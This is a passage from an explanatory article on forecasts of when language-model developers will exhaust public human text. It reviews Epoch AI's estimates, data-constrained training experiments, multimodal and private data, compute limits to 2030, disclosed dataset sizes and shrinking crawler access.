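A developer who cannot get more text can still undertrain, which means building a larger model than is optimal for the amount of text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the benefit with the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, holding the dataset at 300 trillion tokens. A larger model reduces only the error that comes from having too few parameters. In compute-optimal training, this is about as large as the error from having too little text, so even an infinitely large model would only about halve the sum of the two, which is the removable part of the loss. With unlimited text, that part is roughly proportional to computation to the power −0.15, so halving it takes about 100 times the computation. Undertraining can therefore match the benefit of at most two orders of magnitude of normal scaling. Achieving this requires two to three orders of magnitude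 of extra computation, and Villalobos and colleagues thought it could sustain slowing progress for three to six years.

Villalobos and colleagues also pointed to better algorithms. An Epoch AI study had found that the computation needed to reach a given performance falls by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.8. Computation depends on both model size and the amount of data. If the savings fall equally on the two, the amount of text required drops by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, about half of what is needed to offset the annual growth in demand of 0.38 orders of magnitude. They said they did not know what share of the progress came from using less data.

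Newer experiments test these ideas by deliberately limiting the amount of training text. The "slowrun" benchmark, described in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), gives every participant the same 100 million tokens and almost unlimited computation. The most detailed study, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), fixed the supply at 200 million tokens.

They found that undertraining does not work as the formula predicts if developers train in the usual way. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, because it memorized the training text instead of learning general patterns. Too many passes had the same effect. The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that keeps the parameters small. At about 30 times the usual strength, the loss fell steadily with size again:

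loss = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43,

with N in billions of parameters. The floor of 3.43 is the best that an infinitely large model could reach on this text.

Training several models separately and averaging their predictions lowered the floor to 3.34, and to 3.27 when the researchers chose settings that suited a group. Combining larger models with larger groups gave the best result. The usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match it. Running many models at once takes a lot of computation, but a single small model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83% of the benefit.

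A factor of 5.17 would postpone full use of the stock by almost two years. The usual method in this comparison already included repeated passes, so this gain is in addition to the benefit of repetition. But the factor is an extrapolation to infinite computation, and any real training run would gain less. The forecast also involves about 100 trillion unique tokens, 500,000 times as many as the experiment used. Kim and colleagues predict from their trend lines that the gain will persist with more text, but nobody has tested this near that scale.

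Other researchers have changed what the model has to predict. An ordinary language model predicts the next token, while a diffusion language model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random places, so each pass over the same text trains it on different predictions. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), Ni, Liu and colleagues trained a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of Python code for about 150 passes. It overtook an ordinary model trained under the same conditions. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports the same result with 100 million tokens, though the diffusion models needed much more computation before they overtook the ordinary ones.

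The advantage of diffusion models may come mainly from the random hiding of tokens rather than from diffusion itself. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reaches this conclusion and reports that ordinary models do as well or better with similar random disruption and stronger weight decay. Ni and colleagues had found that adding noise helped ordinary models but didn't close the gap. In either case, the usual training methods, which developers designed for plentiful text, leave a good deal unlearned when text is scarce.

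### Images, video and private text

The remaining option is to use data other than public text. Villalobos and colleagues converted the amounts of such data into text tokens, but two of their calculations contain errors.

| Source | Published estimate, trillion tokens | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 300 | 300 |
| Video | 1,350 | about 4,000 |
| Closed online platforms | 760 | 760 |
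| Private messages | over 1,000 | over 1,600 |

"Will We Run Out of Data?" estimates about 30 tokens per picture. This is a middle value between a study that equated a picture with at least three tokens of text and image models that use hundreds of tokens per picture.

They applied the same value to each second of video. People upload about 1 trillion seconds of video to YouTube every year, so ten years of uploads come to

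1 trillion × 10 × 30 = 300 trillion tokens.

The paper gives 100 trillion tokens. YouTube accounts for about 7% of internet traffic, and dividing by that share gives about 4,000 trillion tokens for all video. The published figure of 1,350 trillion comes from using 10 tokens per second in the calculation.

Villalobos and colleagues argued that video would not change their results much because there was about as much of it as web text. The corrected figure for video is eight times the raw stock of the indexed web, so this argument no longer works as stated. If every image and video token were as useful as a text token, adding both to the web would delay the date by about 31 months instead of 20. That would move the median from 2028 to 2030, which is still inside the published range. The estimate of 30 tokens a second for video is also little more than a guess. If the useful part of a video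 is mostly speech, at no more than 4 or 5 tokens a second, the total drops to about 600 trillion.

Science has much larger stores of data. Astronomy and genomics produce the equivalent of about a million trillion tokens, but most of this data is repetitive or noisy, and it is unclear how much a language model could learn from it.

Private text is closer to what language models already use. To estimate the amount on closed platforms, Villalobos and colleagues divided the text on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Reddit by each site's share of web traffic and averaged the results. For messages, they started from the 100 billion that Meta's apps handled each day in 2020. A sample of WhatsApp messages averaged 5.66 words, which they converted to 4.5 tokens. At 0.8 words per token it should be about 7, since they multiplied where they should have divided. (Their estimate for email, on the same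 page, has the conversion the right way round.)

"Will We Run Out of Data?" calculated that text from platforms and messages together would delay the limit by about a year and a half. Correcting the message length adds only two or three months to that delay, so it does not affect the conclusion.

"Will We Run Out of Data?" gives reasons to doubt that developers would get even that much. Using private messages would gravely violate the privacy of people who never expected it, and would probably lead to lawsuits. Social media posts are also likely to be worse training material than web pages. Because competing companies each hold part of this text, no single training run is likely to include all of it.

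## Use in scaling forecasts and the record to December 2026

Two months after publishing the rewritten forecast, Epoch AI used its estimate of the stock in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024), which examined whether the computation in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. Epoch AI considered four possible obstacles (power, chips, data and delays inside the computing cluster) and worked out the largest training run that each would allow.

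### From a stock of text to a limit on computation

The compute-optimal rule also works in reverse, giving the computation that a dataset of D tokens calls for:

C = 0.3 × D².

For the 500 trillion tokens of the indexed web, this gives 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP, which Epoch AI rounds to 8 × 10^28. Epoch AI also explains that the web holds about 30 times as much text as the largest known dataset, so training on all of it would take 30 times the data and 30 times the parameters, or 900 times the computation. If training computation grows fourfold a year, training runs would reach that size in about five years, in 2029.

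The 2024 paper gave a median of 2028 for a similar amount of text. The extra year comes from assuming slower growth in dataset size. If computation quadruples each year, a compute-optimal dataset doubles each year, whereas datasets grow 2.4-fold a year in the paper's historical trend. Going from 15 to 500 trillion tokens takes five years at the first rate and four at the second.

Errors in the estimated stock of text affect the compute limit more than the forecast date, because halving the text cuts the possible computation to a quarter. The 500 trillion token figure is the raw stock, which includes duplicates, although Epoch AI describes it as deduplicated in this calculation. With the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens, the limit drops to 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP.

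Epoch AI then added other media, estimating that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. It counted each image or second of video as 22 text tokens. This is because an efficient image encoder turns a picture into 32 tokens, each carrying about 11/16 as much information as a text token (the encoder's vocabulary has 2^11 entries, and a typical text vocabulary has 2^16). Images and video together come to roughly 400 trillion tokens, and audio would add only 50 to 100 trillion.

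Epoch AI concluded that images and video would allow training runs ten times larger than text alone would. Its own figures imply a smaller gain. Adding 400 trillion tokens to 500 trillion gives 1.8 times the data, which would allow a little over three times the computation. A roughly tenfold increase in computation would require tripling the data, which Epoch AI elsewhere calls plausible.

Given the uncertainty in all these inputs, the limit set by data ranges from 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. To illustrate the upper end, Epoch AI starts with 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 4 quadrillion of images and video, doubles the total for growth by 2030, discards 80% as low-quality and trains on the rest ten times. The result is about 20 quadrillion tokens. This calculation counts ten passes as ten times the data, whereas the 2024 paper capped the gain from repetition at a factor of 5.

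| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power from sites across the US | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data, including images, video and audio | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency limits the size of training runs because data must pass through a model's layers one after another, and a larger model has more layers and needs more batches of data. Beyond some size, a run cannot finish within a reasonable number of months, however many chips it uses.

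Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would be feasible by 2030, and that power would probably be the first constraint, followed by chips. A compute-optimal run of that size needs about 820 trillion tokens, more than the indexed web held in 2024. Epoch AI expected the web to grow by half by 2030, which would nearly close the gap, but only if developers used low-quality text too. Ranking power and chips ahead of data therefore depends on images, video or repeated passes over the same text making up the difference.

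Epoch AI left synthetic data out of these limits, but it estimated how much computation generating the data would take. Suppose the new model has N parameters and the model that writes the text was trained with a tenth as much computation. The writing model then has about N/3.2 parameters and uses about 2N/3.2 FLOP per token. Earlier Epoch AI work had found that step-by-step reasoning takes ten times as much computation per output and improves the output about as much as ten times the training computation would. At that rate, writing D tokens takes about 6.3 × N × D FLOP, nearly the same as training on them. Synthetic data would thus double the computation needed for a run, equal to about six months of growth in computation. Epoch AI called this very speculative, since nobody had yet shown that it worked for pretraining a frontier model.

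A year later, Epoch AI expected the text to run out sooner. Its *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, said that developers could plausibly exhaust public text before 2027, but that data as a whole would not run out by 2030. Epoch AI now estimated that datasets were growing 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, starting from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, they would reach 100 trillion in spring 2026 and 300 trillion in spring 2027. Running out before 2027 therefore requires either a stock somewhat below Epoch AI's central estimate or overtrained models.

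Epoch AI gave two reasons for its confidence about data as a whole. The first was that images, video and audio might increase the supply tenfold or more, which would add a little over two years at the new growth rate. The second was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which needs very little human text. Epoch AI cited an estimate that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 was trained using tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems, from which trillions of tokens of solutions were generated. It therefore expected the human-written part of training datasets to grow more slowly. That would undercut the forecast's main assumption, because demand would slow before the text ran out.

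### How others used the forecast

According to Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, Stanford University's 2024 AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, still used Epoch AI's 2022 estimate, which implied that companies could run out of text within months. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, by then expected public data to last another five or six years. That is later than the median in the forecast that replaced the 2022 estimate in June 2024, but within its range.

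O'Brien's article on the new version gave the full range of 2026 to 2032, but PBS put "as early as 2026" in the headline when it ran it. The range is an 80% interval, so the forecast gives roughly a one-in-ten chance of the event happening by 2026. The event is a single training run using a dataset as large as the stock, which is narrower than the headline suggests. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of the paper, compared the situation to a gold rush that depletes a natural resource. Unlike mined gold, text remains available for further training, so datasets would stop growing but developers could still use them.

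Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the limit was much closer. In *Situational Awareness*, an essay series from June 2024, he noted that Common Crawl holds more than 100 trillion tokens but simple deduplication leaves about 30 trillion, so Llama 3 was already using most of what was available. Epoch AI's estimate is higher mainly because it includes indexed pages that Common Crawl has not collected, which developers would have to gather themselves.

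Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and had led research there, told the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that pretraining as people knew it would end. He argued that computing power was still growing but data was not, because "we have but one internet". His experience gives his view some weight, but he offered no measurement that could confirm or correct Epoch AI's dates.

### Disclosed datasets and the forecast trend

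If the largest datasets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens in early 2024 and grew at the paper's rate of 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, they would have reached roughly 100 to 150 trillion by December 2026. The best public evidence comes from developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because many of these developers publish the number of training tokens. The table compares some of these figures with the trend projected from Llama 3.

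| Model and developer | Release | Disclosed, trillion tokens | Trend, trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 18 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 14.8 | 27 |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | April 2025 | about 40 | 36 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | April 2025 | about 22 | 36 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | about 36 | 36 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 15.5 | 45 |
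| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | about 30 | 69 |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu) | February 2026 | 28.5 | 75 |

In April 2025 the largest disclosed datasets matched the trend. The datasets for the two models from early 2026 are less than half the size the trend implies. Even the earlier match is weaker than it appears, because the forecast covers public human text and these totals include other material. Meta counted images, video and posts from Facebook and Instagram, and Alibaba included text written by its own models. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, some of which may repeat its earlier training data.

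Even with a lag of this size, the date would stay within the forecast's published range. If the largest dataset held 40 trillion tokens in December 2026 and growth then resumed at the old rate, the largest dataset would reach 400 trillion tokens in mid-2029.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their datasets, so it is unknown whether the leading laboratories are also behind the trend. One indirect clue comes from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), in which the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as writing that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less.

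A compute-optimal run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 18 trillion tokens, and one with 100 trillion tokens would take 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Most of the year's Claude models therefore used at most a thirtieth of the compute of the run in the forecast's main case. They could still have used a very large dataset if Anthropic overtrained them heavily. A run of 10^26 FLOP can cover 100 trillion tokens if the model has no more than about 167 billion parameters, which means at least 600 tokens per parameter. Many models now use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those parameters count here. Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion at a time, had more than 2,000 tokens per parameter, so a ratio of 600 is quite possible. McCandlish's statement also leaves out other companies' models and any that Anthropic has not released.

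### Whether pretraining still improves

Pretraining loss has kept falling over time at both Anthropic and OpenAI, whereas it should be levelling off if a shortage of text were already holding back pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's pretraining loss since its first Claude model, two weeks after OpenAI published its own figures. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so the later stages of training cannot account for the improvement. Anthropic's largest drop came with an unreleased model from November 2026, whose loss 机器之心 describes as far below that of its predecessors.

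The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has recently been falling faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. OpenAI measured perplexity on a fixed sample from its own codebase, so the figures show progress at predicting code. The faster rate is based on less than a year of data.

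One possible explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and spare computing power at once. If so, the slow years had more to do with problems at one company than with a lack of text. Neither company's curve shows how much of the improvement came from more text, larger models, better algorithms or better selection of text.

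Better data selection can make a large difference. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public datasets and training recipes, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better datasets reduced the computation needed for a given test performance by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, ten million times less than the limit McCandlish mentioned, and the tests were fairly easy. If the result holds for large models, developers have been getting much more out of each token, which reduces their need for additional text. But stricter selection also shrinks the usable stock, so the net effect could be to make the date earlier or later.

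Progress in capabilities has depended less on pretraining since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score on an index that combines many benchmarks, and that score rose almost twice as fast in the latest two years as in the two before. The rise sped up in about April 2024, close to when reasoning models trained with much more reinforcement learning appeared. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Capabilities could therefore keep improving quickly even if the text ran out when forecast, so their growth is weak evidence of whether the forecast dates are right.

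### Changes in the supply of text

The web has also changed since Epoch AI measured it, and part of it is no longer human writing. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detection model on 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs that AI had written or edited them. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

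The second figure is less certain because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew Research Center cautions that these are not a random subset of the web. A separate study using the Internet Archive also found 35% for newly published websites, which makes a large error less likely. The detector wrongly flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. In early 2026, AI text appeared on 9.4% of .com pages but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

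Removing a tenth of the stock would bring the forecast date forward by only about six weeks at the paper's growth rate. If a third of new pages are AI-written, human text also grows more slowly than the index, but "Will We Run Out of Data?" already assumed growth of at most 10% a year.

Website owners have meanwhile begun to refuse crawlers. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues of the Data Provenance Initiative, which audits training data, measured the restrictions in C4, a cleaned dataset derived from Common Crawl. Within a year, owners had used robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, to close off at least 5% of C4's tokens and at least 28% of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, began blocking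 AI crawlers by default for new customers.

How much text this removes depends on whether developers comply, since robots.txt is only a request. Blocking also doesn't affect copies that developers already hold. If developers lost all of the 45%, the date would be about eight months earlier, while losing only the 5% would make it three weeks earlier. But the text at risk is higher in quality than average. In its August 2024 report, Epoch AI likewise expected copyright to have little effect on the total volume of text but to affect books and reputable news outlets disproportionately.

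Some developers have responded by buying books. Court records in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a California copyright case, showed that Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that this was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. At 100,000 words each, a million books contain about 125 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the effective stock. All of the roughly 130 million titles that Google counted in 2010 would provide only about 16 trillion tokens and delay the forecast date by three weeks. Books are worth buying for their quality, but there are too few to sustain the growth in dataset size.
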